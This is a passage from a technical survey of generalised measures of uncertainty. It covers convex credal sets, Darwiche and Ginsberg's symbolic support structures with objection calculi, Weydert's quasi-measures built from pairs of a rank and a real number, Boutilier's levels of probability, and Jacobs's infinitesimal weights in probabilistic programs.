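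Storing and updating the lists also takes work. Fagin and Halpern note that a pair of bounds may be easier to compute with than a whole set of measures, but that it loses information.

### Is a set equivalent to its convex hull?

Halpern's values depend on exactly which measures are in the set, and many researchers think this is too much detail. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) reserves the term "credal set" for closed sets that are also convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. Adding the missing averages to a set gives its convex hull. *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999) argues that a set and its hull are behaviourally indistinguishable. In its framework, a person accepts a gamble if no measure in the set gives it a negative expected value. An average of nonnegative numbers is never negative,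 so the person accepts the same gambles if the hull replaces the set.

Halpern's lists mostly fit this view when we compare events. If Ana and Ben both give U no more probability than V, so does every average of the two, and adding the averages to the list changes nothing. The same is true of their probabilities under a single condition. But averaging can destroy independence. Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli use a coin whose probability of heads may be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5, with independent tosses. Averaging the two extreme measures gives heads probability 0.3 on each toss, but gives two heads probability 0.13, not the 0.09 that independence requires. Heads on the first toss therefore raises the probability of heads on the second to about 0.43. Halpern concludes that a set and its hull may differ in which events are independent, even if they lead to the same behaviour.

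Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) also argue in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* that betting at the average's odds can lose money. Someone who did so would pay $13 for a ticket worth $100 if both tosses land heads, and would sell for $25.50 a ticket worth $150 if heads comes first and then tails. The expected loss on the two bets is zero if the probability of heads is 0.1 or 0.5, and positive for every value in between, reaching $10 at 0.3. This is a good reason not to use the average for betting odds. It does not refute Couso and colleagues, since a person who takes only gambles that are acceptable under every measure would reject this pair of bets, with or without the hull.

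Other decision rules do separate the two sets. Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one measure. In an example from Kyburg and Pittarelli, an option comes second under each of two measures (3.56 to 4.38 and 2.94 to 3.13) but first under their average, so the rule permits it for the hull but not for the original set. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, state that choices under this rule distinguish any two different sets of probabilities.

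Couso and colleagues acknowledge an exception of their own. Two urns have the same unknown proportion of red balls, which is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and someone draws one ball from each. A gamble pays 3 for red then white, 1 for two reds and nothing otherwise. Its highest expected value is 1.12. If one first takes the hull of the proportions, which includes every value from 0.5 to 0.8, the maximum rises to 1.125, at 0.75. The answer therefore depends on whether one takes the hull before or after combining the two draws.

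Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, address a similar problem in programming languages. In one example, a fair coin decides between two branches, and each branch uses a draw from an urn of unknown contents to choose a colour. One branch chooses red or green, and the other chooses red or blue. The possible results depend on whether the branches share an urn. If they do, an even chance of red and blue is impossible when the draw is certain to come out one way, but with separate urns it is possible. Liell-Cock and Staton name each unknown choice and keep a function from the possible choices to probability distributions, much as Halpern keeps a function from an index to probabilities. They prove that combining these functions before taking the convex set gives bounds at least as tight as combining the convex sets.

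## How do Darwiche and Ginsberg calculate without numbers?

Darwiche and Ginsberg dropped the requirement that support for a claim be numerical. It can also be a sentence, such as the reason one would have for rejecting the claim. In his doctoral thesis, *A Symbolic Generalization of Probability Theory* (1993), Darwiche traces the idea to his work on a program that monitored patients in intensive care. When he asked the expert for probabilities, the expert often replied, "I don't have these numbers", and colleagues did not want to base decisions on some of the probabilities the program computed. If the benefits of probability theory depend on numbers, he wondered, why had nobody proved it? And if they don't, why did no calculus offer them without numbers? He and Ginsberg, his supervisor, had published the core of their answer in 1992, in a paper with the same title as the thesis.

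### From coherent beliefs to a sum

A state of belief Φ, as Darwiche and Ginsberg define it, gives each sentence of a propositional language a degree of support from some set S. At the start, S has no order and no operations. They ask a coherent state of belief to have five properties:

- A0. Equivalent sentences have the same support.
- A1. Contradictions have the same support in every state of belief.
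- A2. Tautologies have the same support in every state of belief, and it differs from the support for contradictions.
- A3. The support for "if A then B" is a function of the support for "not A" and the support for "A and B".
- A4. If A entails B and B entails C, and A and C have the same support, then B has that support too.

Because of A0, we can treat a sentence as an event, the set of worlds in which it is true. A1 and A2 provide the values ⊥ and ⊤.

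The sum comes from A3, which is stated in terms of conditionals. In propositional logic, "if A then B" is true exactly when either "not A" or "A and B" is true, and these two are mutually exclusive. Any mutually exclusive sentences U and V can take these roles if we let A be "not U" and B be V. So A3 makes the support for "U or V" a function of the supports for U and V when they are mutually exclusive. This function is ⊕ (Theorem 1). Adding ⊥ to a value leaves it unchanged. Every value a also has some b with a ⊕ b = ⊤, because "A or not A" is a tautology.

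The sum then defines an order (Theorem 2), in which a ≤ b if there is some c with a ⊕ c = b. Under A4, two different values cannot each be ≤ the other. If a ⊕ c = b and b ⊕ d = a, then a ⊕ c ⊕ d = a, and by A4 a ⊕ c = a, so b = a. In Halpern's framework, the order is instead part of the plausibility measure from the start.

A state of belief rejects a sentence if it gives the sentence support ⊥, and accepts a sentence if it rejects the negation. Every accepted sentence has support ⊤, but a sentence can have support ⊤ without being accepted. For example, if the only degrees of support are "possible" and "impossible", someone who knows nothing about Tweety can regard both "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is not a bird" as possible. Both sentences then have support ⊤, and neither is accepted. Darwiche and Ginsberg therefore distinguish support from belief. They count A as no more believed than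 B if A has no more support than B and "not B" has no more support than "not A".

### Division before multiplication

Six further properties describe what happens when a state of belief comes to accept a sentence that it did not reject:

- A5. Everything already accepted stays accepted.
- A6. Accepting an accepted sentence changes nothing.
- A7. Accepting "A or B" does not lower the support for A.
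- A8. If A has the same support after accepting C as after accepting "B and C", then B has the same support after accepting C as after accepting "A and C".
- A9. If two states of belief give "A or B" equal support and A unequal support, then their supports for A remain unequal after each accepts "A or B".
- A10. The support for A after accepting "A or B" is a function of the earlier supports for A and for "A or B".

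A10 yields a division, which we can write as ⊘. The sentence A is equivalent to "(A and B) or A", so by A10 the support for "A and B" after accepting A depends only on the earlier supports for "A and B" and for A. Once the state accepts A, the part of B that lies outside A has support ⊥, so B has the same support as "A and B". Writing Φ(B|A) for the support for B after accepting A, we get Theorem 3:

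Φ(B|A) = Φ(A and B) ⊘ Φ(A), provided that Φ(A) is not ⊥.

The other five properties become rules for division, for the pairs of values on which it has a use:

| Property | Rule for division |
|---|---|
| A5 | ⊥ ⊘ a = ⊥ |
| A6 | a ⊘ ⊤ = a |
| A7 | a ⊘ b ≥ a |
| A8 | If a ⊘ b = c ⊘ d, then a ⊘ c = b ⊘ d |
| A9 | If a ⊘ c = b ⊘ c, then a = b |

Darwiche and Ginsberg call S, together with its sum and division, a support structure. They define the product last, using division. By A9, only one value a can satisfy a ⊘ b = c, and c ⊗ b is that value. This gives Theorem 4, Φ(A and B) = Φ(B|A) ⊗ Φ(A). Darwiche observes that without A9 there would still be an account of how beliefs change, but in general no product.

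He prefers to start from division because it predicts a new state of belief from an old one, whereas multiplication works backwards from the new state to the old. Halpern instead starts from conditional plausibility and a product, which lets his approach cover more cases. Darwiche and Ginsberg's system cannot represent the driver who is certain of her new battery but has an opinion about what a flat battery would do, because conditional support there comes only from division, and division by ⊥ is undefined.

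A8 requires irrelevance to be mutual, so if learning B makes no difference to A, learning A makes no difference to B. This also excludes min-based conditioning, which satisfies Halpern's conditions. Under min-based conditioning, the nested events A, B and C break the rule because, once C is given, B is irrelevant to A but A is relevant to B.

Darwiche agrees that people find conditional judgments easier to supply than unconditional ones, so in practice much of the calculation uses the product. However, he proves that any finite scale with more than two degrees allows pairs of judgments that are inconsistent. Suppose the degrees are ⊥, "doubtful" and ⊤, and an expert finds A doubtful. "A and B" can have no more support than A, so it is either doubtful or ⊥. Dividing by the support for A gives the support for B given A, which must then be ⊤ or ⊥. If the expert also says that B is doubtful given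 A, she contradicts herself. This is a serious limitation on replacing probabilities with a short list of words.

Romas Aleliunas had already published an algebra with a product and no numbers in 1988. *A Summary of A New Normative Theory of Probabilistic Logic* (Aleliunas, 2013) restates it. The values form a partially ordered set, one function serves as ⊗, and another gives the value of "not A" from the value of A. One of his examples generates all its other values from LIKELY and UNLIKELY. He left out additivity because he thought it "essentially forces probabilities to be numbers". Darwiche and Ginsberg have a sum but no function for negation. Requiring one would have ruled out possibility measures and the sentence-valued calculus below. That calculus has a sum, so additivity alone does not force the values to be numbers.

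### Six calculi

Darwiche and Ginsberg's paper gives six examples of support structures. In the last two rows of the table, the degrees of support are sentences, where "true" stands for any tautology and "false" for any contradiction.

| Calculus | Degrees | ⊥, ⊤ | a ⊕ b | a ⊘ b | a ⊗ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | min(a, b) |
| Probability | 0 to 1 | 0, 1 | a + b | a/b | a × b |
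| Ranks | 0, 1, …, ∞ | ∞, 0 | min(a, b) | a − b | a + b |
| Improbability | 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | a + b − 1 | (a − b)/(1 − b) | a + b − ab |
| Consequences | Sentences | false, true | a or b | a or not b | a and b |
| Objections | Sentences | true, false | a and b | a and not b | a or b |

(In the last two rows, a ⊘ b is ⊥ if a is ⊥.)

In the row for classical logic, 1 means only that nothing rules the sentence out. Accepting a sentence then means adding it to a database of known facts.

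Two of the rows restate others. The improbability of an event is 1 minus its probability. For the driver's car, "flat and fails" has improbability 0.91 and "sound and fails" has 0.991. The rule for adding improbabilities gives 0.91 + 0.991 − 1 = 0.901, which corresponds to the familiar probability of 0.099 that the car fails. The consequence of a sentence is the most specific conclusion one can draw from accepting it, and it is similarly the negation of the objection to that sentence. Negating every degree of support changes "and" to "or" and converts one row into the other.

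None of the six calculi determines the support for "A and B" from the supports for A and B alone. Only probability and improbability determine the support for "not A" from the support for A.

### The bird that may be wingless

The objection to a sentence is the most general reason for rejecting it. Suppose someone has the following beliefs about Tweety:

- They have no objection to "Tweety is a bird".
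- Their objection to "Tweety is not a bird" is that Tweety has feathers.
- Their objection to "Tweety is a bird and flies" is that Tweety is wingless.

If there is no objection to a sentence, its value is "false", an objection that can never hold, and this is ⊤ in the calculus. A sentence has less support if its objection holds under more conditions, and an objection that always holds gives it ⊥.

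The sentence "if Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies" is equivalent to "Tweety is not a bird, or Tweety is a bird and flies". To reject an "or", one has to reject both parts, so the objection to the sentence is the sum of the objections to its parts, "Tweety has feathers and is wingless". If Tweety had no feathers, the person could still accept the sentence by denying that Tweety is a bird.

Now the person accepts that Tweety is a bird. Division takes the objection to "Tweety is a bird and flies" and removes the cases covered by the objection to "Tweety is a bird". There are no such cases, so the objection to "Tweety flies" is that Tweety is wingless. Multiplying this by the objection to "Tweety is a bird" gives "wingless or false", which is equivalent to "wingless".

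The removal matters when the person objects to the condition. Darwiche (2013), in *Objection-Based Causal Networks*, imagines an expert who objects to "bird" if the animal is wingless, and who objects to "flies", given that it is a bird, if the animal is abnormal. Each judgment sounds reasonable, but the two are inconsistent, because a conditional objection cannot hold in any case that already counts against the condition, and a wingless animal may well be abnormal. Darwiche fixes this by reading the second objection as "abnormal but not wingless". The product is then "wingless, or abnormal but not wingless", which simplifies to "wingless or abnormal". Dividing this by "wingless" gives back "abnormal but not wingless".

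The objections also show when a person is undecided. In the first example, neither the objection to "bird" nor the objection to "not a bird" holds if Tweety has no feathers, so "Tweety has no feathers" is the person's degree of ignorance about whether Tweety is a bird. Darwiche assumes that people observe only the sentences that receive support, never the objections, because objections serve as quantities. So although the calculus determines what the person would reject if Tweety had no wings, the person cannot learn within it that Tweety has no wings or that Tweety has no feathers.

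Objections are more useful for finding faults. One of Darwiche's examples has two inverters, X and Y, connected in a row. A working inverter turns "on" into "off" and "off" into "on", and a faulty one passes the signal through unchanged. The input is on and the output is off, although two working inverters would have turned it back on. The wire between them could be in either state:

- If the middle wire is on, X failed to invert the signal and Y inverted it. The objection to this case is "X works or Y is faulty".
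- If the middle wire is off, X inverted the signal and Y failed to. The objection to this case is "X is faulty or Y works".

"Or" combines the objections along the circuit within each case, as multiplication combines probabilities along a chain. "And" then combines the two cases, as addition does in probabilistic reasoning by cases. The resulting objection to the observation is "both inverters work or both are faulty". Since the observation did occur, this objection must be false, so exactly one inverter is faulty. Darwiche proved that negating the objection to an observation gives the same diagnoses as an established method in artificial intelligence. He also attached objections to the arrows of causal networks.

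### Pólya's patterns

In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya described five patterns of plausible inference, which he formalised with probability theory:

- Examining a consequence. Verifying a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible.
- Examining a possible ground. Refuting a possible ground for a conjecture can only lower our confidence in it.
- Examining a conflicting conjecture. Refuting an incompatible rival can only raise our confidence in a conjecture.
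- Examining several consequences in succession. Each new consequence that we verify raises our confidence, unless the earlier ones already implied it.
- Circumstantial evidence. If a circumstance is more credible with a conjecture than without it, proving the circumstance can only make the conjecture more credible.

Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, took these patterns as evidence that plausible reasoning requires probability. Darwiche and Ginsberg answered by deriving four of them from A0 to A10.

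In the first pattern, B is a consequence of A, so the state of belief accepts "if A then B" and rejects "A and not B". Suppose it does not reject B.

1. A is the union of "A and B" and "A and not B". The second has support ⊥, so Φ(A) = Φ(A and B).
2. After accepting B, the support for A is Φ(A|B) = Φ(A and B) ⊘ Φ(B) = Φ(A) ⊘ Φ(B).
3. By the rule for A7, this is at least Φ(A).

Verifying B strictly raises the support for A unless B already had full support or the state rejected A (Φ(A) = ⊥). If the support stays the same, then Φ(A) ⊘ Φ(B) = Φ(A), and the rule for A6 lets us write the right-hand side as Φ(A) ⊘ ⊤. If Φ(A) is not ⊥, the rule for A8 then gives Φ(A) ⊘ Φ(A) = Φ(B) ⊘ ⊤. The left-hand side is ⊤ and the right-hand side is Φ(B), so B already had full support.

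In probability theory, the exception for full support covers only consequences that were already certain. With ranks, the exception covers much more, because every event that a person does not disbelieve has rank 0, which is ⊤. Suppose a driver assumes that a dead battery always stops the car. She gives rank 0 to "dead and fails", rank 0 to "not dead and starts", and rank 2 to "not dead and fails", so she has no opinion about whether the car will start. When it fails, the rank of "dead" stays at 0, so its support does not rise. But the rank of "not dead" goes from 0 to 2, and she now believes that the battery is dead. Verifying the consequence therefore makes the conjecture more credible only if we also count the loss of support for its negation, as Darwiche and Ginsberg do when they compare beliefs.

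Three of the other patterns are applications of the first. Refuting a rival to A verifies "not the rival", which is a consequence of A. Verifying several consequences repeats the first pattern, each time starting from the state reached by accepting the earlier ones. If A is a possible ground for B, then "not A" is a consequence of "not B", so refuting A raises the support for "not B". Outside probability, this need not lower the support for B, so the theorem captures Pólya's second pattern only if we count more support for "not B" as less confidence in B.

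Darwiche and Ginsberg left the question of circumstantial evidence undecided. For probabilities, ranks and product-based possibilities, a short argument settles the question. Let a be the support for the conjecture and n the support for its negation, so that a ⊕ n = ⊤. Let p be the support for the circumstance given the conjecture, and suppose its support given the negation is at most p. By cases, the overall support for the circumstance is at most (p ⊗ a) ⊕ (p ⊗ n) = p ⊗ (a ⊕ n) = p. The conjecture therefore does not lower the support for the circumstance. Factoring the support for "conjecture and circumstance" both ways and cancelling shows that the circumstance does not lower the support for the conjecture either. The argument works only if p ⊗ n exists, which the general definition of a support structure does not guarantee.

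### Where the framework is too narrow

Darwiche and Ginsberg acknowledge that A3 excludes Dempster-Shafer belief functions. Halpern's Alg1 excludes them too, so their exclusion is no reason to prefer his framework. Darwiche replies that if belief functions only give lower and upper bounds on probabilities, a weaker version of his calculus could use the intervals between the bounds as degrees of support. This weaker calculus would not recover the belief functions, and such intervals have no sum in general, as we saw with the two mechanics' bounds.

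A3 also excludes a close relative of the objection calculus, one that measures the support for a sentence by its justification, the most general reason for accepting it. Someone who has no evidence about Tweety has no justification for "bird" and none for "not a bird", but is always justified in accepting "bird or not a bird". The misshapen coin example showed the same problem with numbers instead of sentences. The framework suits measures of how far a claim is from being refuted, such as possibility, but not measures of how far it is from being proved, such as necessity, except where the two coincide, as in probability.

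Friedman and Halpern criticise the order derived from the sum. Suppose a driver considers only two causes, a flat battery and an empty tank, and finds the battery more plausible. The derived order matches her ranking only if adding some value to the tank's value gives the battery's. But the only event left to add is the flat battery, which brings the total to ⊤. If the battery's value is below ⊤, the order therefore makes the two causes incomparable, although she ranked them.

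She could avoid this by choosing a support structure whose order already fits, for instance by giving the battery rank 0 and the tank rank 1. With more causes, though, a cause with a lower rank outweighs any number of causes with higher ranks taken together, which she may not have meant. Ranks also don't help someone who leaves some worlds incomparable.

The thesis requires addition to be associative only for meaningful sums. This restriction answers Friedman and Halpern's counterexample but leaves a gap in Theorem 2. To prove that the derived order is transitive, Darwiche regroups a sum without checking that it is meaningful.

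The six-world measure that completed their counterexample shows that A0 to A4 do not by themselves guarantee a partial order. It satisfies all five conditions, and since 3 ⊕ 9 = 12 and 12 ⊕ 1 = 13.5, the derived order has 3 ≤ 12 and 12 ≤ 13.5. But it does not have 3 ≤ 13.5, because only one event has the value 13.5 and no part of that event has the value 3. The six calculi in the table are unaffected, because their sums are associative. Darwiche and Ginsberg also asked whether their framework could support a decision theory, and *Decision Making for Symbolic Probability* (2012) later proposed one.

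## How does Weydert combine ranks with probabilities?

A driver who uses ranks can keep reasoning after she learns that her new battery is flat, but twenty equally implausible faults are together no more plausible than one of them alone. With probabilities the faults add up, but conditioning on an event of probability 0 gives 0/0. In *General Belief Measures*, Weydert (1994) looked for a system that avoids both problems. He listed the conditions that any substitute for probability should meet, sorted the systems that meet them into three kinds, and built one whose values are pairs of a rank and a positive real number.

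### Ten postulates

Weydert calls his generalised measures quasi-measures. A quasi-measure R takes its values from a valuation algebra, which is a set of values with a sum, a product and an order. With ⊕, ⊗, ⊥ and ⊤ in place of his symbols, he requires the following:

- I.0. The events form an algebra.
- I.1. R(∅) = ⊥, R(W) = ⊤, and R(U or V) = R(U) ⊕ R(V) if U and V are disjoint.
- I.2. ⊕ is commutative and associative, and adding ⊥ changes nothing.
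- I.3. ⊗ is commutative and associative. Multiplying by ⊤ changes nothing, and multiplying by ⊥ gives ⊥.
- I.4. ⊗ distributes over ⊕.
- I.5. The order is total, so one of any two different values is the smaller.
- I.6. If a ≤ b, then a ⊕ c ≤ b ⊕ c.
- I.7. If a < b and c is not ⊥, then a ⊗ c < b ⊗ c.
- I.8. If a ≤ b, then a ⊕ c = b for some c.
- I.9. If a ≤ b, then b ⊗ c = a for some c.

These rules hold for all values, whereas Halpern's distributivity and cancellation apply only to meaningful combinations. The six-world measure, whose sum depended on the grouping, is therefore not a quasi-measure. Weydert admits that the properties of "or" justify I.2 only for values that events can have, and that he extrapolates it to the rest.

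Ordinary probability meets the postulates because the scale doesn't stop at 1. Halpern capped sums at 1, and distributivity then failed for 0.5 × (0.8 ⊕ 0.8). Weydert's model uses all the non-negative real numbers, so 0.8 ⊕ 0.8 is 1.6, and 0.5 × (0.8 ⊕ 0.8) and (0.5 × 0.8) ⊕ (0.5 × 0.8) both equal 0.8. No event has a value above ⊤, but intermediate sums can.

Weydert defends the accessibility conditions, I.8 and I.9, by appealing to what he calls valuation freedom. Suppose "the car fails" has the value b, and a is any smaller value. A person should be free to give the value a to a more specific event, such as "the car fails and the battery is flat". The remaining failures then need a value that brings the total back up to b, and I.8 guarantees that one exists. The flat battery also needs a conditional value given the failure, which I.9 guarantees.

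He gives two reasons for the total order, formal convenience and the needs of decision theory. (*Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility* (2012) later noted that one can define an expected utility for quasi-measures.)

### Why division has one answer

Halpern took conditional plausibility as basic, but Weydert derives it. He defines R(U|V) as the value w that solves

R(U and V) = R(V) ⊗ w.

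"U and V" is part of V, so its value is at most R(V), and I.9 guarantees a solution w to R(V) ⊗ w = R(U and V). If R(V) is not ⊥, the solution is unique. If there were two different solutions, one would be smaller by I.5, and its product with R(V) would also be smaller by I.7, so the two products could not both equal R(U and V). This is the central part of his Theorem 2.1. The solution also cannot exceed ⊤, because the product would then exceed R(V).

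By Theorem 2.2, the values conditional on V form a quasi-measure again. The only real work is to check the sum. For disjoint U and U′, distributivity gives

R(V) ⊗ (R(U|V) ⊕ R(U′|V)) = R(U and V) ⊕ R(U′ and V) = R((U or U′) and V).

The expression in brackets therefore solves the equation that defines R(U or U′|V), and that equation has only one solution.

If R(V) is ⊥, Weydert sets every value conditional on V to ⊥, which breaks Halpern's rule that W always has the value ⊤. If we leave those values undefined instead and cap sums at ⊤, every quasi-measure satisfies Halpern's four algebraic conditions. I.5 and I.7 even give cancellation for all pairs of values.

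### The product comes from a group

The postulates tightly constrain ⊗. Weydert's Theorem 2.3 states that the values from ⊥ to ⊤, excluding ⊥, always form the positive half of an ordered commutative group, with ⊗ as the operation and the order reversed. An ordered commutative group is a totally ordered set with an operation that, like addition of integers, is commutative and associative, has a neutral element and inverses, and respects the order. The positive half of the integers is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Weydert constructs the other half of the group the way mathematicians construct the negative integers from the natural numbers.

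The group is the integers for whole-number ranks. For probabilities it is the real numbers, because −log maps the numbers between 0 and 1 to positive reals and turns multiplication into addition.

A scale with any value x strictly between ⊥ and ⊤ must therefore have infinitely many such values. By I.7, x ⊗ x is less than x, x ⊗ x ⊗ x is less than x ⊗ x, and so on, and none of these products is ⊥. This rules out short scales such as "impossible, doubtful, fully plausible", which Darwiche and Ginsberg's framework admits.

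### What can we add to ⊤ without changing it?

Probability and product-based possibility have the same product and differ only in their sum. Weydert classifies sums by asking which values leave ⊤ unchanged when we add them to it. There are three cases:

- Only ⊥ does. This is the case for probability, since adding any positive number to 1 gives more than 1. It remains true if we allow infinitesimals.
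- Some values above ⊥ do, but ⊤ does not.
- Every value up to and including ⊤ does. This is the case for ranks and possibilities.

By Theorem 2.4, whichever case holds for ⊤ also holds for every other value above ⊥. For example, if ⊤ ⊕ v = ⊤, multiplying both sides by x gives x ⊕ (x ⊗ v) = x.

In the third case the sum has to be the maximum. Since ⊤ ⊕ ⊤ = ⊤, multiplying by x gives x ⊕ x = x for every x. Now let x ≤ y. Applying I.6 twice, we get

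y = ⊥ ⊕ y ≤ x ⊕ y ≤ y ⊕ y = y,

so x ⊕ y = y, the larger of the two. Weydert calls the measures of this kind ranking measures.

### Ranks that are not whole numbers

We can turn any ordered commutative group into a scale of ranks by taking its positive half, reversing the order and putting ⊥ at the bottom. The real numbers give a scale that includes 0.301, the rank for a possibility of 0.5, which the whole-number scale lacks. *A Plausibility Semantics for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) uses these real-valued ranks for default reasoning.

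Not all of Spohn's original ranks fit Weydert's framework, because Spohn allowed infinite ordinals, which continue the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1 and so on. Their addition is not commutative, since 1 + ω equals ω but ω + 1 is larger. Weydert considers replacing it with a commutative addition, but I.9 would still fail, because no ordinal added to 1 in this way gives ω. A group that contains ω must also contain ω − 1. Infinitely high ranks in Weydert's framework can therefore take values of the form mω + n, where m and n are integers and n may be negative if m is positive.

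Weydert also drops Spohn's rule that the rank of an event is the smallest rank among its worlds. In a lottery with infinitely many tickets, exactly one of which wins, a person may find each ticket equally surprising as the winner and give each one rank 1. Under Spohn's rule, "some ticket wins" would then also have rank 1, but it is certain and must have rank 0. Weydert's definition allows rank 1 for every non-empty finite set of tickets and rank 0 for every infinite set. The rank of the union of two events is still the minimum of their ranks, which is all that I.1 requires.

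### Pairs of a rank and a real number

The second of the three cases is where ranks and probabilities combine. A cumulative measure gives an event a pair (a, r), in which a is a rank and r is a positive real number. Weydert allows any scale of ranks, but whole numbers are enough to show how the pairs work:

- At the same rank, the real numbers add: (a, r) ⊕ (a, s) = (a, r + s).
- At different ranks, the sum is the pair with the more plausible rank, and the other pair disappears.
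- In a product, the ranks add and the real numbers multiply: (a, r) ⊗ (b, s) = (a + b, r × s).

We compare two pairs by rank first, and by real number only if the ranks are equal. The value ⊤ is (0, 1), and ⊥ is a separate value with infinite rank and real part 0.

Suppose the driver had a new battery fitted yesterday and believes that it is sound.

| World | Value |
|---|---|
| Battery sound, car starts | (0, 0.99) |
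| Battery sound, car fails | (0, 0.01) |
| Battery flat, car fails | (1, 0.9) |
| Battery flat, car starts | (1, 0.1) |

"The battery is flat" has the value (1, 0.9) ⊕ (1, 0.1) = (1, 1). "The battery is sound" has the value (0, 1), which is ⊤, and adding (1, 1) to it changes nothing. She can therefore fully believe that the battery is sound without treating a flat battery as impossible.

Now a tester shows that the battery is flat. The conditional value of a failure is the w for which (1, 0.9) = (1, 1) ⊗ w, namely (0, 0.9). The rank is now 0, so the value is an ordinary probability of 0.9. With pairs, this number follows from the values of the worlds, whereas in Halpern's version of the example the driver had to supply it as a separate judgment.

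We can read (a, r) as r × εᵃ, where ε is infinitesimal. Goldszmidt and Pearl kept only the exponent, while the pair also keeps the coefficient. If twenty mutually exclusive faults each have the value (2, 1), together they have (2, 20), which is more than any one of them has alone. But a flat battery with the value (1, 1) still outweighs all twenty, and would outweigh any finite number of such faults.

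### Why the real part may exceed 1

Suppose instead that the car fails and the driver has no tester. "The car fails" has the value (0, 0.01) ⊕ (1, 0.9) = (0, 0.01). The value w of a flat battery given the failure satisfies (1, 0.9) = (0, 0.01) ⊗ w, so w = (1, 90). She still believes that the battery is sound, but a flat battery has become ninety times as plausible as it was. If real parts could not exceed 1, the equation would have no solution and I.9 would fail. The pair (1, 90) is still less than ⊤ because its rank is less plausible.

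The number 90 cannot be meaningfully compared with real parts at rank 0. If we chose an ε one fifth as large, every real part at rank 1 would become five times as large and every one at rank 2 twenty-five times as large, without changing any comparison. The failure multiplied the earlier value by 90, and that factor does not depend on the choice of ε.

The rules for the sum are less arbitrary than they look. Weydert wants the values at rank 0 to add like ordinary probabilities, and distributivity then carries the rule to every other rank:

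(a, r) ⊕ (a, s) = (a, 1) ⊗ ((0, r) ⊕ (0, s)) = (a, 1) ⊗ (0, r + s) = (a, r + s).

By I.8, we must be able to add something to (1, 1) to reach the larger value (0, 0.5). If the sum of two pairs with different ranks is the pair with the better rank, we can add (0, 0.5). If we instead kept the better rank and added the real parts, we would have to add (0, −0.5), whose real part is negative.

Absorption loses information. "The car starts" has the value (0, 0.99) ⊕ (1, 0.1) = (0, 0.99), the same as "the battery is sound and the car starts". The first event is true in every world where the second is, and in one more that the driver considers possible, yet the two count as equally plausible. If she kept both terms, the first would have a larger value, 0.99 + 0.1ε.

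A year later, in *Defaults and Infinitesimals*, Weydert (1995) adopted full infinitesimal probabilities. He wanted to measure the information in a belief state by its entropy, which requires logarithms. He called cumulative measures "heterogeneous" and sometimes less adequate, though still a real option in practice. He also showed how to recover ranks from infinitesimal probabilities by giving two values the same rank if neither is infinitely smaller than the other. Between any two of these ranks there is another. For example, the rank of √ε lies between those of 1 and ε.

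### Boutilier's levels of probability

Boutilier (1993), in *The Probability of a Possibility*, had already combined the two kinds of measure. He gives each possible world a degree of possibility and a positive weight, and compares weights only between equally possible worlds. After learning V, a person looks at the most possible worlds in V. The new degree of belief in U is the share of their weight that lies in U. This agrees with ordinary conditioning whenever V has positive probability, and also works when V has probability 0. One can think of the method as a list of probability measures, one for each level of possibility. The person uses the most possible one that gives V positive probability.

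When the driver learns that the battery is flat, Boutilier's rule gives failure a probability of 0.9, just as the pairs do. When she learns only that the car has failed, the most possible world left is the one with a sound battery, so the rule gives a flat battery probability 0, even though it has become ninety times as plausible.

Weydert's main objection is that Boutilier's events, in Weydert's notation, have values (a, r) in which r is a probability and so cannot exceed 1. I.9 then fails, and nothing can be exactly twice as plausible as a flat battery with the value (1, 1), even though a sound battery is far more plausible. Weydert also objects that Boutilier relies on possibility measures, which cannot represent the infinite lottery. Boutilier's definition also requires every set of levels to have a most possible one, which Weydert considers artificial.

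These objections matter little for a single revision with finitely many worlds, since Boutilier's rule gives all the degrees of belief the person needs, but they matter more for repeated revisions. Boutilier left open how to update the lower levels, and noted that if a revision moves worlds from different levels to the same one, it is unclear how to compare their weights. On Weydert's scale, a person can lower the plausibility of a world by multiplying its value by a pair. For example, (0, 0.99) ⊗ (1, 1) = (1, 0.99), which we can then add to any other value of rank 1. The person still has to choose the multiplier, including its real part.

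### The same arithmetic in probabilistic programs

Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, uses nearly the same pairs to fix a fault in software for statistical models. One of his programs draws a person's height from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.7 metres and then flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, the program conditions on a noisy measurement of the height being exactly 2 metres. An exact measurement has probability 0, so the runs with heads should drop out and the average height should stay at 1.7 metres. But standard implementations weight those runs by a probability density, which depends on the unit of length, so switching from metres to centimetres changes the answer.

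Jacobs replaces the exact measurement with an interval of infinitesimal width. In Weydert's notation, a run with heads has a weight of rank 1 and a run with tails has a weight of rank 0, so adding a heads weight to a tails weight leaves the tails weight unchanged. If every run conditions on one exact measurement, all the weights have rank 1 and their real parts determine the average. *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (2018) uses a similar method, which counts the densities in each run and tracks the weight separately.

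Jacobs also proved that the pairs give correct limits. Suppose a calculation with ε yields r × εⁿ without dividing by zero. If we replace ε with a small real number x and divide the result by xⁿ, the quotient approaches r as x shrinks to 0.

Unlike Weydert, whose real parts are positive and so never cancel, he allows real parts that are zero or negative, and leading terms can then cancel. For instance, (ε + ε²) − ε gives 0 instead of ε², because the first addition discards ε². Wilson (1995), in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, has the same problem with values that record only a sign and a power of ε. The sum of a positive and a negative quantity of the same order could have that order or any smaller one, so Wilson adds special values for these undetermined results.

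### What does not fit

Friedman and Halpern objected that quasi-measures exclude too many systems. Belief functions are excluded because they have no sum. They argued that conditional possibility is also excluded, but this is true only of the min-based kind, whose product cannot be extended to all pairs of values as the postulates require. Product-based possibility is not excluded because it is a ranking measure with real-valued ranks.

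Their remaining example is a partial order on worlds, which I.5 rules out. Weydert had anticipated this, noting in one sentence that sets of valuations can model partiality. Suppose the driver finds a flat battery more plausible than a broken starter but has no view on how an empty tank compares with either. We can represent her beliefs by the set of all ranking functions that put the battery ahead of the starter. The tank comes first in some of these and last in others, so the set leaves it incomparable with both.

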